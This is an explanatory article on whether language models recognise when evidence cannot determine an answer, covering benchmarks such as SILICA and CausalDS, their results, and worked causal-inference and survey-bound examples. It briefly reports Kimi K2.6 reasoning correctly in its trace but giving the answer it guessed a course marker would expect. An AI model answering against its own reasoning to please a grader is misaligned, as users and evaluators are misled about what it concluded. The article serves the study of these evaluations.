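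Alpay and Alakkad keep the number of possibilities finite by using arithmetic modulo a prime, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They calculate that, with four unknowns modulo 5, four random equations determine all the unknowns only 76 percent of the time, and five do so 95 percent of the time. A program that draws equations at random would therefore often produce a kind of problem that the word-problem benchmarks lack, with enough equations but too low a rank to determine every unknown.

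### From 256 languages to 16

In SILICA's published example, a language has eight features with two settings each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible languages. Four features concern pairs of words. For instance, *levu* means "see" and *bati* means "help", or the reverse. The other four concern grammar, such as whether sentences begin with the subject or the verb.

The prompt then gives a logical rule that links the features. The rule depends on two conditions: the noun *reze* means "dog" rather than "bear", and an adjective pair and a verb pair are either both in their listed order or both swapped. If both conditions hold, the rule fixes the meaning of another noun, *helu*, and leaves the word order open. Otherwise, it fixes the word order and leaves the meaning of *helu* open.

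The rule removes exactly half of the languages. The three pairs in the switch have eight possible settings, and the other five features allow 32 languages for each setting. The rule fixes one of those five features, which leaves 16 languages per setting and 8 × 16 = 128 in total.

Three dictionary facts follow: *pudo* means "red", *levu* means "see" and *reze* means "dog". Each fact halves the number of possible languages, from 128 to 64, 32 and 16. The adjective and verb pairs are both in their listed order and *reze* means "dog", so the switch is on. The rule then requires the pair containing *helu* to be in its listed order too, so *helu* means "fox" in all 16 remaining languages.

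The answer to "What does *helu* mean?" is therefore "fox". If the question is about word order, the correct reply is to abstain, because eight of the 16 languages put the subject first and the other eight put the verb first. The certificate lists two surviving languages that differ only in word order.

The program that generated the problem had picked one of the 16 as the true language, and it happened to be subject-first. A model that replies "subject first" would match it, but Xu and Guan count the reply as wrong because the evidence fits a verb-first language equally well.

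Changing only the third fact turns the switch off and reverses both verdicts:

| Third fact | Meaning of *helu* | Word order |
|---|---|---|
| *reze* means "dog" | "fox" in all 16 languages | Subject first in 8, verb first in 8 |
| *reze* means "bear" | "fox" in 8, "owl" in 8 | Verb first in all 16 languages |

### Closing off shortcuts

A certificate proves that the answer key is right, but a model could still give the right reply for the wrong reason. For example, if most unanswerable questions were about grammar, a model could score well by abstaining on grammar questions.

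Xu and Guan found such leaks in their own first two designs and rejected both. In the first, a rule that used only the question and the amount of evidence reached 93 percent balanced accuracy. The second removed that leak, but the number of surviving hypotheses was public and revealed every label. In the final version, every problem starts with 128 possible languages, and 16 remain consistent with the evidence.

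The pairing of questions described earlier is the main protection, because a program that ignores the question gets one of each pair wrong. A program that reads the question but ignores the facts also fails, because the same question changes from answerable to unanswerable when the facts change. The questions come in groups of eight, two for each of four sets of facts.

Several checks support the design. Simple classifiers trained on the words or characters of the problems scored exactly 50 percent on new ones. Another classifier, given the settings of the three known word pairs and the type of question, also scored 50 percent, but it scored 100 percent when its input included whether the switch was on. So the difficulty lies in applying the rule to the facts, which is what the test is meant to measure. However, these checks cover only the shortcuts that the researchers thought of.

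The prompt also contains everything a solver needs, since an ordinary program that read only the prompt got all 12,288 questions right. Going through all 256 languages typically takes about 5,600 logical operations, but a solver who spots the switch needs at most four to decide whether to answer.

### Silent answers are unrelated to identification

To separate a model's judgment from its general willingness to answer, Xu and Guan define the decision signal:

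decision signal = (share of identified questions answered) − (share of non-identified questions answered).

A perfect solver has a signal of 1. A model that always answers, always abstains, or answers a random 40 percent of questions has a signal of 0. If every reply is in a valid format, balanced accuracy is one half plus half the signal. GPT-4o's results on the deepest TreeCut problems give a signal of about 0.37.

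The signal does not measure whether the answers are correct, so SILICA also reports how often a model gives the right value when it answers an identified question. A model that ignores the facts would get half of these right.

The main experiment used eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described the whole procedure, from listing the languages to checking whether the remaining ones agree, and told the models to reason silently and return only a decision and a value. All eight signals were between −0.010 and +0.017, and no model got all eight questions right in any of the 192 groups. Only four models, all versions of Qwen2.5, replied in a valid format often enough for their scores to be informative.

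Larger models abstained more without becoming more selective. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question. The 14B version answered 44 percent of the identified questions and 45 percent of the non-identified ones, and the 32B version abstained on nearly all of both kinds. On a balanced score that also requires the right value, the 7B model got 24.9 percent and the 32B model 49.5 percent, slightly below the 50 percent that a program would get by always abstaining. When the four models answered an identified question, they gave the right value about half the time, as they would by chance.

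Rewording the prompt changed how often the models answered but not when they did so. Xu and Guan tried a shorter prompt and, separately, one that described the switch so that the models did not have to go through all 256 languages. The signals of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B stayed close to zero with both prompts.

### The effect of a reasoning trace

Silent reasoning is a severe restriction, since a model has to carry out the procedure without writing down any intermediate results. Xu and Guan therefore tested a much larger open model, Qwen3-235B, and the small Qwen3-1.7B, each with and without a reasoning trace, keeping everything else the same. The table gives the average output length in tokens, the word fragments that models write.

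| Model | Trace | Tokens per question | Decision signal | Right value when answering an identified question | Complete groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | No | 13 | −0.005 | 48.9% | 0 of 192 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 5,427 | +0.431 | 87.8% | 11 of 192 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | No | 19 | −0.001 | 44.9% | 0 of 192 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 3,868 | +0.029 | 44.7% | 0 of 192 |

Without the trace, the 235B model did no better than the smaller ones, so its size alone does not explain the improvement. With the trace, it answered about seven in ten identified questions and three in ten non-identified ones. It clearly distinguished the two kinds, but it still answered many questions on which it should have abstained.

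The count of 11 complete groups makes Qwen3-235B look weaker than it is. Alpay and Alakkad point out that a model that gets each part of a task right independently with probability s gets all k parts right with probability sᵏ. It would therefore have to answer about 92 percent of the questions correctly to complete half of the groups of eight. At Qwen3-235B's accuracy, independent errors would leave about eight complete groups, close to the 11 observed. The decision signal is therefore a better summary of what the trace achieved.

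Writing more did not help every model. The small Qwen3 model wrote nearly 4,000 tokens per question and gained almost nothing. The researchers also gave two Qwen2.5 models, which have no built-in reasoning mode, a scratchpad to use before replying. With it, the 32B model answered 84.5 percent of the identified questions, up from 2.5 percent, but it answered the non-identified ones almost as often, and its signal rose only from +0.003 to +0.009. The 14B model also answered more, but its signal stayed near zero. The trace may help only models that are both large and trained to reason, but one successful model is not enough to establish that.

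### Limits, and evidence on stronger models

SILICA's negative result is narrow. The informative silent results come from one family of open models released in 2024, and the one success comes from a compressed version of an open model. The languages are artificial, and every problem uses the same underlying pattern, a switch that settles one question and leaves the other open. Xu and Guan encode this pattern in four ways, but a model that learned to look for the switch could solve every problem.

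The prompt also states the procedure and lists the possibilities, so the test measures whether a model can check for identification, not whether it would think to do so. A model could pass SILICA and never run such a check unless told to. A model could also fail because it loses track of the logic, yet still notice an obvious gap in an ordinary question.

SILICA includes no leading closed model, so it does not show that current frontier models would fail. Three other 2026 tests with machine-checked answers suggest that many frontier models would do well.

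In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given a set of premises. "Unknown" means that the premises imply neither the conclusion nor its opposite, so its truth is not identified. An automatic theorem prover checked the labels of the 2,880 problems. The decision signals below are calculated from the reported share of each answer.

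| Model | Answered when identified | Answered when not identified | Decision signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 2.2% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 96.9% | 1.0% | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 25.4% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 44.8% | 8.0% | 0.37 |

Reasoning again made a large difference, but the errors were of the opposite kind. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 rarely gave a definite answer when the correct answer was "unknown", but it also replied "unknown" to 88 percent of the conclusions that the premises refuted. It seems to have abstained whenever it could not find a proof, without establishing that none existed.

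In some cases, the model failed to abstain because it used outside knowledge. In one problem, the premises include the false statement that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the question is whether no natural number is a Mersenne number. DeepSeek-V3.2 used the fact that Mersenne numbers have the form 2ⁿ − 1, and are therefore odd, to conclude that no natural number is one. The correct answer was "unknown", because the premises do not define Mersenne numbers.

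These scores may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the form of a conclusion gives a clue to its label. Conclusions that follow from the premises are generally "if … then" statements, and the unknown ones are not. SILICA's paired questions were designed to remove such clues.

The second test bears on whether models check for identification without instructions. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) used rules that refer to each other in a loop, such as "e is true if f is not" and "f is true if e is not". These two rules allow two consistent outcomes, one where only e is true and one where only f is true, so the truth of e is not identified. Logic has several conventions for reading "not" in such loops, and in one condition the prompt did not name any. In that condition, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a definite answer only if at least one consistent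 outcome existed and all consistent outcomes gave the same answer. Otherwise they replied that the answer could not be determined. This is essentially the rule that is spelled out in SILICA, but here the models applied it by default. The two models gave the same response on all 120 problems.

When the prompt named a convention, both models got every problem right. One of the conventions labels some statements "undefined", and on those items two of the three open models usually gave a definite answer, Llama3-8B on 74 percent and DeepSeek-R1 32B on 71 percent. DeepSeek-R1's figure partly reflects how it reported its answers, since it concluded "undefined" in about 80 percent of its traces on these items. The label also differs slightly from non-identification. If a third statement is true whenever e or f is, it is true in both outcomes above, but it is still undefined under this convention.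 All the problems in the main test were equally complex, so the perfect scores may not extend to harder ones.

In the third test, Alpay and Alakkad asked models to prove their verdicts. For each of 12 problems in modular arithmetic, a model had to return either the combination of equations that determines the answer or two solutions that fit the equations but give different answers, so it could not get credit by guessing that the answer was undetermined. In one unanswerable problem with three unknowns, a model correctly returned (0, 3, 0) and (1, 3, 4), which both fit the equations but differ in the first unknown. Qwen3 14B, a small open model that was allowed to reason at length, got all 12 right, compared with 7 for Mistral Medium 3.1 and 3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Alpay and Alakkad left out frontier models because these solve the whole set, but they publish no scores for those models.

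In all these tests, the prompt gives the rules that determine which possibilities remain. In the causal tasks of Leban and colleagues, a model must first work out which explanations of the data the assumptions allow. On these tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes answered when the information did not determine the quantity and sometimes abstained when it did.

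## Causal effects that the data cannot determine

Suppose half the pupils at a school attend tutoring. Of those who attend, 82 percent pass an exam, compared with 48 percent of the rest. The head teacher wants to know how much the pass rate would rise if every pupil attended instead of none. This is the average treatment effect, the mean change in an outcome if everyone in a population were treated instead of no one.

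The figures could mean that tutoring raises every pupil's chance of passing from 48 to 82 percent. They could also partly reflect differences in motivation, which the school did not record. Suppose half the pupils are motivated, and 80 percent of them attend, compared with 20 percent of the unmotivated. Suppose also that tutoring raises the chance of passing from 80 to 90 percent for motivated pupils and from 40 to 50 percent for the others. The pass rate is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent among pupils who attend and 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48 percent among those who don't.

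The two explanations would produce the same observed data, but the effect is 34 percentage points under the first and 10 under the second, so the data cannot determine it.

A causal graph is a diagram of such an explanation, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the second explanation, arrows run from motivation to both tutoring and passing, and from tutoring to passing. Motivation is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and it is unobserved because the data do not include it.

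The graph is one of the maintained assumptions. Leaving out an arrow assumes there is no direct effect, which is a stronger assumption than including it, since an arrow allows an effect of any size, including zero. If we assume a graph without motivation or any other common cause, the effect is identified and equals 34 points. Data on attendance and exam results alone cannot show whether that graph is right.

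### The back door and the front door

If the school had recorded motivation, we could compare attenders with non-attenders separately among motivated and unmotivated pupils, then average the results using each group's share of the whole school. This is back-door adjustment:

P(pass | do(tutoring = x)) = Σₘ P(pass | tutoring = x, motivation = m) P(motivation = m).

The "do" means that we set tutoring to x for everyone instead of observing who chose it. The formula gives a pass rate of 70 percent if everyone is tutored and 60 percent if no one is, so the effect is 10 percentage points.

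A back-door path is a route through the graph from treatment to outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Back-door adjustment works if the recorded variables block every such path and none of them is an effect of the treatment. It also requires some treated and some untreated people in every group we compare. Adjusting for more variables can make the estimate worse. If tutoring works by making pupils practise, comparing only pupils who practised equally removes the effect we want to measure. Adjusting for a common effect of two variables, called a collider, can create an association between them even if neither affects the other.

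Front-door adjustment can succeed when the confounder is unobserved. Suppose tutoring affects results only by getting pupils to finish a workbook, and motivation affects whether they finish it only through attendance. Of the pupils who attend, 70 percent finish the workbook, compared with 20 percent of the others. Their pass rates are:

| | Finished the workbook | Did not finish it |
|---|---|---|
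| Attended tutoring | 88% | 68% |
| Did not attend | 64% | 44% |

Nothing confounds the first step, so tutoring raises the share who finish by 50 points. For the second step, we compare pupils with the same attendance, which blocks the path through motivation. Finishing the workbook raises the pass rate by 20 points in both rows. The effect of tutoring is therefore 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, the same answer as before, although nobody measured motivation. In general, if w is the value of the intermediate variable, then

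P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σₓ′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′).

Back-door and front-door adjustment do not cover every case. In 2008 Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl published an algorithm that takes a graph with its unobserved variables marked and either returns a formula for the effect or reports failure. The algorithm is complete, meaning it never fails when a formula exists. When it fails, two causal models with that graph can imply the same data but different effects, like the two explanations of the exam results.

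This verdict relies only on the graph and does not assume that the relationships are linear or take any other particular form. An effect that the graph does not identify can therefore become identified under a further assumption. The verdict also applies to only one quantity. Leban and colleagues note that a graph can identify the average treatment effect without identifying the effect on the people who were treated, or the part of the effect that passes through an intermediate variable.

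### How CausalDS produces its questions

Leban and colleagues use these algorithms to write the answer key for CausalDS. A program first picks a small graph pattern, such as a chain or a common cause, from a catalogue, and sometimes attaches one or two more patterns at a shared variable. A language model then names the variables and writes a story about them. Automated audits compare the names and the story with the graph, and send back any story that omits or reverses an arrow.

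In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields. Irrigation also depends on the soil's permeability, which nobody observes, and both irrigation and permeability affect erosion. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, so it is an instrument.

Next, the program gives each variable an equation and generates a table of data. It often replaces some variables with noisy measurements and supplies their true values for only a small share of the rows. This makes effects harder to estimate but does not change whether they are identified, because these variables count as observed in the answer key. Standard software applies the identification algorithms to the hidden graph.

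The tested model receives the story and the data, uses a command line in a sealed environment, and writes its answer to a file. If the quantity is not identified, the correct answer is to abstain explicitly, for example by writing "null" or "unknown". Questions about the size of an effect come with data whether or not the effect is identified, so the model can always compute some number.

The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based partly on published studies and existing benchmarks. Non-identified effects are rare in published work, so the researchers set the share of these tasks by hand. The hard exam has 200 tasks, with more questions about effects and noisier measurements. The answer is not identified in 16 tasks on the realistic exam and 56 on the hard one. The researchers ran each of twelve models three times on each exam.

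### Abstention on the two exams

The percentages below, like the GPT-5.5 figures given earlier, cover the tasks where the model abstained or should have abstained. The three columns for each exam add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding.

| Model | Realistic: correct | Realistic: missed | Realistic: false | Hard: correct | Hard: missed | Hard: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
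| GPT-5.5 | 72.5 | 21.8 | 5.7 | 72.7 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.4 | 39.6 | 0.0 | 56.8 | 30.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2 | 38.8 | 2.0 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.6 | 41.7 | 3.7 | 74.2 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.1 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 84.1 | 14.7 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.0 | 48.0 | 3.9 | 83.0 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| K2-MoVA 36B | 47.9 | 41.1 | 10.9 | 63.4 | 19.8 | 16.8 |
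| GLM 5.3 | 45.8 | 54.2 | 0.0 | 67.2 | 21.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 41.2 | 52.9 | 5.9 | 46.9 | 34.3 | 18.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 34.4 | 63.6 | 2.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29.1 | 65.2 | 5.7 | 35.2 | 44.6 | 20.2 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to abstain when it should have twice in 48 attempts on the realistic exam and never on the hard one. No other model did nearly as well on both exams. The ranking of the other models on the realistic exam is uncertain, because each of its 16 tasks is worth about six percentage points and the three runs repeat the same tasks. The hard exam is better for comparing models because it has more tasks.

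This table makes false abstentions look more common than they are as a share of all identified tasks. On the hard exam, GPT-5.5 answered about one in eight of the 56 non-identified tasks and wrongly abstained on about 8 percent of the other 144.

Many models understood which variable in the story affected which but still drew the wrong conclusion about what the data could determine, so misreading the story does not explain the missed abstentions. On the realistic exam, 17 tasks required the model to reconstruct all or part of the graph from the story alone. The twelve models did so perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts, and three of the six failures were safety refusals by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Recognizing when the data cannot determine an answer also seems separate from answering identified questions correctly. On the same exam, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered every identified question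 with a yes-or-no or similar answer, but it missed about 40 percent of the abstentions.

Most models abstained more accurately on the hard exam than on the realistic one, probably because most of the non-identified tasks on the realistic exam involve an instrument, while the hard exam has a wider mix. In 13 of the hard exam's tasks, the confounder is unobserved but the data include two variables that it affects, and ten of the twelve models got more than 92 percent of these right. On the 22 tasks built around an instrument, scores ranged from 30 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Fable's scores on the two exams differ partly because it refused some of the realistic stories on safety grounds, and the researchers removed stories that triggered such refusals before drawing up the hard exam.

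Many models recognised a non-identified effect in one run and missed it in another. The hard exam has 22 non-identified tasks that ask for an average treatment effect. Gemma 4 abstained at least once in three attempts on 73 percent of them, but in all three attempts on only 18 percent. GPT-6 Astra abstained every time. A user who asks a weaker model once may therefore get a number that the model would decline to give on another try.

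The story's subject can also affect a model's answer. Leban and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 ten problems, each told as four stories with the same underlying data and answer. Most answers barely changed between stories. But on an identified front-door problem, both models wrongly abstained for the same two stories and attempted an estimate for the other two. On a non-identified problem, Qwen changed its verdict to "identifiable" when the story described a rain gauge and a satellite that both measured the unobserved rainfall. Some methods use two such measurements to identify an effect, but they need further assumptions, which Qwen neither stated nor checked.

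False abstentions were most common on front-door problems. The models cited an unobserved common cause and concluded that the effect could not be identified, without checking whether an intermediate variable could be used to identify it. On one such task, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.5 and K2-MoVA abstained in all three runs, while GPT-6 Astra and Fable gave a number each time. The head teacher would make the same mistake by concluding that the effect could not be determined because nobody had recorded motivation, even though the workbook data were enough.

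### What an instrument identifies

Across both exams, Leban and colleagues counted 796 answers that wrongly treated a quantity as identified. Of these, 502 came from graphs built around an instrument, and another 243 came from larger graphs that contained something like an instrument. The most common mistake by far was therefore to assume that an instrument identifies the average treatment effect.

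To see what an instrument identifies, suppose the school recorded neither motivation nor workbooks but gave a random half of its pupils a voucher for tutoring. Of the pupils with a voucher, 70 percent attended tutoring and 67 percent passed, compared with 30 percent and 63 percent of those without. Random assignment makes the vouchers unrelated to motivation, and we assume that they affect results only through attendance.

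If tutoring has the same effect τ on every pupil, we can write the outcome as Y = τX + E, where X is attendance and E contains everything else that affects results, including motivation. The voucher Z is unrelated to E, so Cov(Y, Z) = τ Cov(X, Z), where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two variables move together. Dividing gives

τ = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(X, Z) = (67 − 63) / (70 − 30) = 0.10.

The effect is 10 percentage points, and it is identified as long as the voucher changes attendance. If the voucher did not change attendance, the equation would become 0 = τ × 0, the same rank failure as in the supply-and-demand example.

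The calculation changes if some pupils benefit more than others. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, give the standard result for a treatment and an instrument that each take two values. If the instrument never discourages anyone from taking the treatment, the ratio is the average effect among people whose treatment it changes. Economists call these people compliers. Under that assumption, the school's data divide the pupils into three groups:

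| Pupils | Share | Pass rate without tutoring | Pass rate with tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend with or without a voucher | 30% | Not observed | 90% |
| Attend only with a voucher | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Never attend | 30% | 40% | Not observed |

The average treatment effect depends on the two missing entries. If they are 80 and 50 percent, tutoring helps everyone by 10 points, and the average effect is 10. If they are 90 and 40 percent, tutoring helps only the middle group, and the average effect is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Both cases produce the same data, so the average treatment effect is not identified, though the data do bound it.

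The head teacher can still use the voucher data to rule out tutoring as the explanation for the whole 34-point gap. If there were no confounder, 71.8 percent of pupils with a voucher and 58.2 percent of those without would have passed, but the actual figures are 67 and 63 percent.

The irrigation story has a similar gap because farmers never irrigate fields with impermeable soil, however large the subsidy. No data from those fields can show what irrigation would do to them, so estimating the average effect over all fields requires an assumption about how those fields would respond.

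### A mistake or an unstated assumption

An instrument identifies the average effect if the effect is constant, so a model that claims identification is not always wrong. Whether it has made a mistake depends on whether the question allows the assumption of a constant effect and whether the model states that assumption in its answer.

The reasoning traces from one task about irrigation show several ways to reach the wrong answer. The models had to name the recorded variables that must not be used for adjustment. They could instead reply that the effect was identified by some method other than adjustment, or that it was not identified at all. The second reply was correct, but seven of the twelve models chose the first in all three runs.

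Gemma 4 asserted without justification that the instrument identified the effect. Qwen 3.6 checked that the subsidy was a valid instrument but did not consider whose effect it would identify. Both made clear reasoning errors, because neither stated the assumption that would have made its conclusion follow.

Claude Opus 4.8 noted that the effect might be identified if the relationships were linear and additive, then wrongly claimed that the story described them that way. Opus had no data to check in this task, and its final answer did not indicate that it relied on this assumption.

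Kimi K2.6 correctly reasoned in its trace that an instrument might identify only the effect among compliers, but then guessed that the question came from a course whose marker would expect the other answer. Testing only its final answer would therefore understate what it could work out.

Gemini 3.1 Pro first made the usual claim, then corrected itself because irrigation in the story switches on at a threshold, which is not a linear relationship. Its answer was right, but its reason was incomplete. The threshold determines whether farmers irrigate, and the formula for τ still works with such a threshold if irrigation has the same effect on erosion in every field. The effect is not identified because the story gives no reason to assume it is the same in every field.

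On a harder task with data, Opus wrote that the effect was not identified without further assumptions but estimated it anyway. It assumed a constant effect on the basis of an ordinary regression, but a regression on the recorded variables cannot rule out that the effect varies with an unrecorded one. The instrument also explained only 0.6 percent of the variation in the treatment, so even if the assumption were true, the estimate would be very sensitive to sampling error.

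Outside an exam, the reply "10 points, if tutoring helps every pupil equally" would be correct. The head teacher could reject the assumption, or decide that the effect among pupils who respond to vouchers is the one that matters for a voucher scheme. The answer "10 points" is misleading if it states no condition, or states one that contradicts the given facts. CausalDS requires a number, a label or an abstention, so its scores do not distinguish answers based on a reasonable but unstated assumption from answers based on a misunderstanding of instruments.

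Leban and colleagues read the traces of eight models and found the first statement of a plan in each. That plan already contained the error in 61 percent of wrong answers to questions with discrete answers, including missed abstentions. The models then often carried out a full analysis. On the hard exam, they used a median of 116,000 tokens when they missed an abstention and 26,000 when they abstained correctly. A long calculation therefore does not show that a model has checked whether the quantity is identified.

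### Refusals that name what is missing

In CausalDS, the story supplies the graph, and a model can abstain correctly with a single word. Someone who asks about a real study usually needs to know what is wrong with the evidence and what would fix it. *CausalT5K* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can provide this, using more than 5,000 short cases in fields such as medicine and economics. In about 3,200 of them, the model must identify what is missing.

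A good reply must identify the type of problem, ask for the information that would resolve it, and decline to endorse the causal claim. For the tutoring data, it would name confounding, ask whether more motivated pupils chose to attend, and decline to attribute the 34 points to tutoring. Geng and colleagues mark a reply as failing if it identifies the problem correctly but still concludes that the evidence suggests an effect. By that standard, Opus would have failed the harder task with data described above, because it recognised the problem but gave an estimate anyway.

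The benchmark scores valid and invalid claims separately. In early experiments, Geng and colleagues saw models accept only 40 percent of valid claims while rejecting 96 percent of invalid ones. On a balanced set, accuracy would be 68 percent, which could look moderate even though the models reject most valid claims. The decision signal defined earlier would be 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36. Some cases have a second version in which someone disputes the model's answer, to test whether the model abandons a correct judgment under pressure.

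CausalT5K counts an instrument as a valid research design. This is consistent with CausalDS because the two benchmarks concern different claims. If a random voucher changes pass rates and can do so only through tutoring, then tutoring must affect some pupils' results. That supports the claim that tutoring affects results, but it does not determine the average effect over all pupils.

The answer key is less certain than the one in CausalDS. According to Leban and colleagues, people wrote the types of case, a language model expanded them, people reviewed the results, and a program checked some labels against rough causal structures. Whether a realistic story omits an essential fact is partly a matter of judgment, so these labels are not proven correct.

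### Scoring the research design apart from the estimate

Sawarni and colleagues took 174 questions about 139 real datasets from 73 published papers and three textbooks. For each question, a model must describe a research design and then give an estimate with its standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty. Scoring the two parts separately shows whether a wrong number comes from a bad design or from a mistake in the calculation.

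The most common design is difference-in-differences, with 67 questions. It compares how a treated and an untreated group change over time, and assumes that without treatment both would have changed by the same amount. Another 44 questions use a cutoff, such as a minimum exam score for a scholarship, and compare people just above and just below it. Instrumental variables are used in 22 questions, and most of the rest use back-door adjustment.

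A description counts as correct only if every part is right, including the design, the treatment, the outcome and the exact quantity that the design identifies. The control variables must include all those needed for adjustment and none that would bias the result. The tested model named the right general design for 81 percent of the questions but got the full description right for only 38 percent.

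This scoring can detect the instrument error without requiring the model to abstain. With an instrument, the correct quantity is usually the average effect among compliers. A model that calls it the average treatment effect for the whole population gets the description wrong, even if its number matches the published one. The overall score of 38 percent does not show how often this happened, because it combines every kind of mistake in the description.

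The benchmark cannot measure how often a model answers when it should abstain, because its creators chose published studies with a clear and defensible design. Its answer key also relies on those studies' assumptions, so an answer can match the key even if, for example, a paper wrongly assumes that an instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment.

### The same evidence for a different question

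An instrumental variable provides good evidence about the effect on compliers but does not determine the effect on everyone else. A model can therefore make a mistake if it responds to the quality of the evidence without checking which question the evidence addresses. Kong and Li (2026) isolate this problem in *Same Evidence, Different Target* by repeating the evidence word for word and changing only the question.

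In one example, treated and comparison schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before a programme began. This supports a difference-in-differences analysis of sixth-grade mathematics but is not evidence about ninth-grade mathematics. In another, letters reminding households to install a smart meter reduce electricity use even in homes that cannot have one, because the letters contain energy-saving tips. This counts against using the letters as an instrument for meters, but it is not evidence about whether the letters also affect electricity use by leading landlords to renovate.

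The test has 49 such pairs. In each pair, the correct label for one question is that the evidence favours or challenges an assumption, and the correct label for the other is that the evidence concerns a different target. A model must label both questions correctly to get credit for the pair, so a model that responds only to positive or negative wording gets none. Two human reviewers without the answer key gave the same label for 95 of the 98 questions.

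Kong and Li trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the internal activations of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, instead of asking the models to write answers. The classifier got both labels right for 18 to 21 pairs, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, it got 21 pairs right, while picking the answer option that the model scored highest got only four right. When Kong and Li removed either the evidence or the question and its context, the classifier got no pairs right.

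The activations therefore contain some information about whether the evidence fits the question, beyond what the model's preferred answers reveal. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found a similar result when they probed for the solvability of mathematics problems. But the classifier failed on more than half the pairs, and the models are small. The experiment also does not show whether a model uses this information when it writes an answer.

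## Bounds when a single value is out of reach

Data that do not identify a quantity can still rule out many of its possible values. To find the bounds, we replace the missing data with the lowest possible values, then with the highest. A survey with missing replies is the simplest case.

### Surveys with missing replies

Suppose we ask 100 people a yes-or-no question. Seventy reply, and 42 of them say yes. The share of yeses among all 100 would be 42 percent if the 30 non-respondents would all have said no, and 72 percent if they would all have said yes. Any number of yeses from 42 to 72 fits the replies, so these bounds are sharp.

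In general, let r be the response rate, m the share of respondents who say yes, and u the unknown share of non-respondents who would say yes. The share among everyone is

rm + (1 − r)u.

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the bounds are rm and rm + (1 − r). The distance between them is 1 − r, the fraction of people whose answers are missing.

Most people would report 42/70, or 60 percent. That answer assumes u = 0.60, meaning that non-respondents would say yes as often as respondents, which statisticians call "missing at random". We cannot test this assumption from the replies, because they include nothing from non-respondents. Manski argues that it is rarely credible when people choose whether to answer.

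The consequences can be large in real polls. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a New York Times/Siena College poll from summer 2024. The pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of 1.4 percent. Among respondents who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4 percent preferred Trump. The table shows how the result depends on assumptions about everyone else. In the last three rows, the margin combines sampling error with the largest error that non-response could cause.

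| Assumption about non-respondents | Trump's share |
|---|---|
| Same preferences as respondents | 54.4% ± 2.5% |
| None | 50.1% ± 49.3% |
| Between 30 and 70 percent prefer Trump | 50.1% ± 19.7% |
| Support for Trump is 0 to 10 points lower than among respondents | 49.5% ± 5.1% |

Interviewing more people at the same response rate would leave the margin in the second row at 49.3 percent. Pollsters usually weight replies so that each demographic group counts in proportion to its size, but they must still assume that respondents in each group resemble its non-respondents. Dominitz and Manski show that weighting does not narrow the range if we know nothing about non-respondents.

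They also recommend the midpoint of the range to a pollster who must give one number without any such assumption. In the survey of 100 people, the midpoint of 0.57 can be wrong by at most 0.15, whereas an estimate of 0.60 can be wrong by as much as 0.18.

This method needs a limit on the missing values. If the survey had asked about income, the replies would put no useful upper bound on the average, because a single non-respondent could be a billionaire. They would still bound the median and the share of people who earn less than 30,000, since a share must lie between 0 and 1. With 30 percent of the answers missing, the median income of all 100 people must lie roughly between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the reported incomes.

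### Worst-case bounds on a treatment effect

Treatment effects involve missing data even when everyone replies, because we never see the same person both treated and untreated at the same time. Suppose half of a group of patients take a drug. Of those who take it, 70 percent recover, compared with 40 percent of the rest. For each patient, the effect is +1 if the drug turns a failure to recover into a recovery, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. What we observe about a patient rules out one of these three values:

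| Patients | Share of everyone | Possible effect on each |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 35% | 0 or +1 |
| Treated, did not recover | 15% | 0 or −1 |
| Untreated, recovered | 20% | 0 or −1 |
| Untreated, did not recover | 30% | 0 or +1 |

A treated patient who recovered might have recovered anyway, but the drug cannot have prevented the recovery. The upper bound on the average treatment effect is 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65, reached if everyone in the first and last rows has an effect of +1 and everyone else has an effect of 0. The lower bound is −0.35, reached if everyone in the two middle rows has an effect of −1 and everyone else has an effect of 0.

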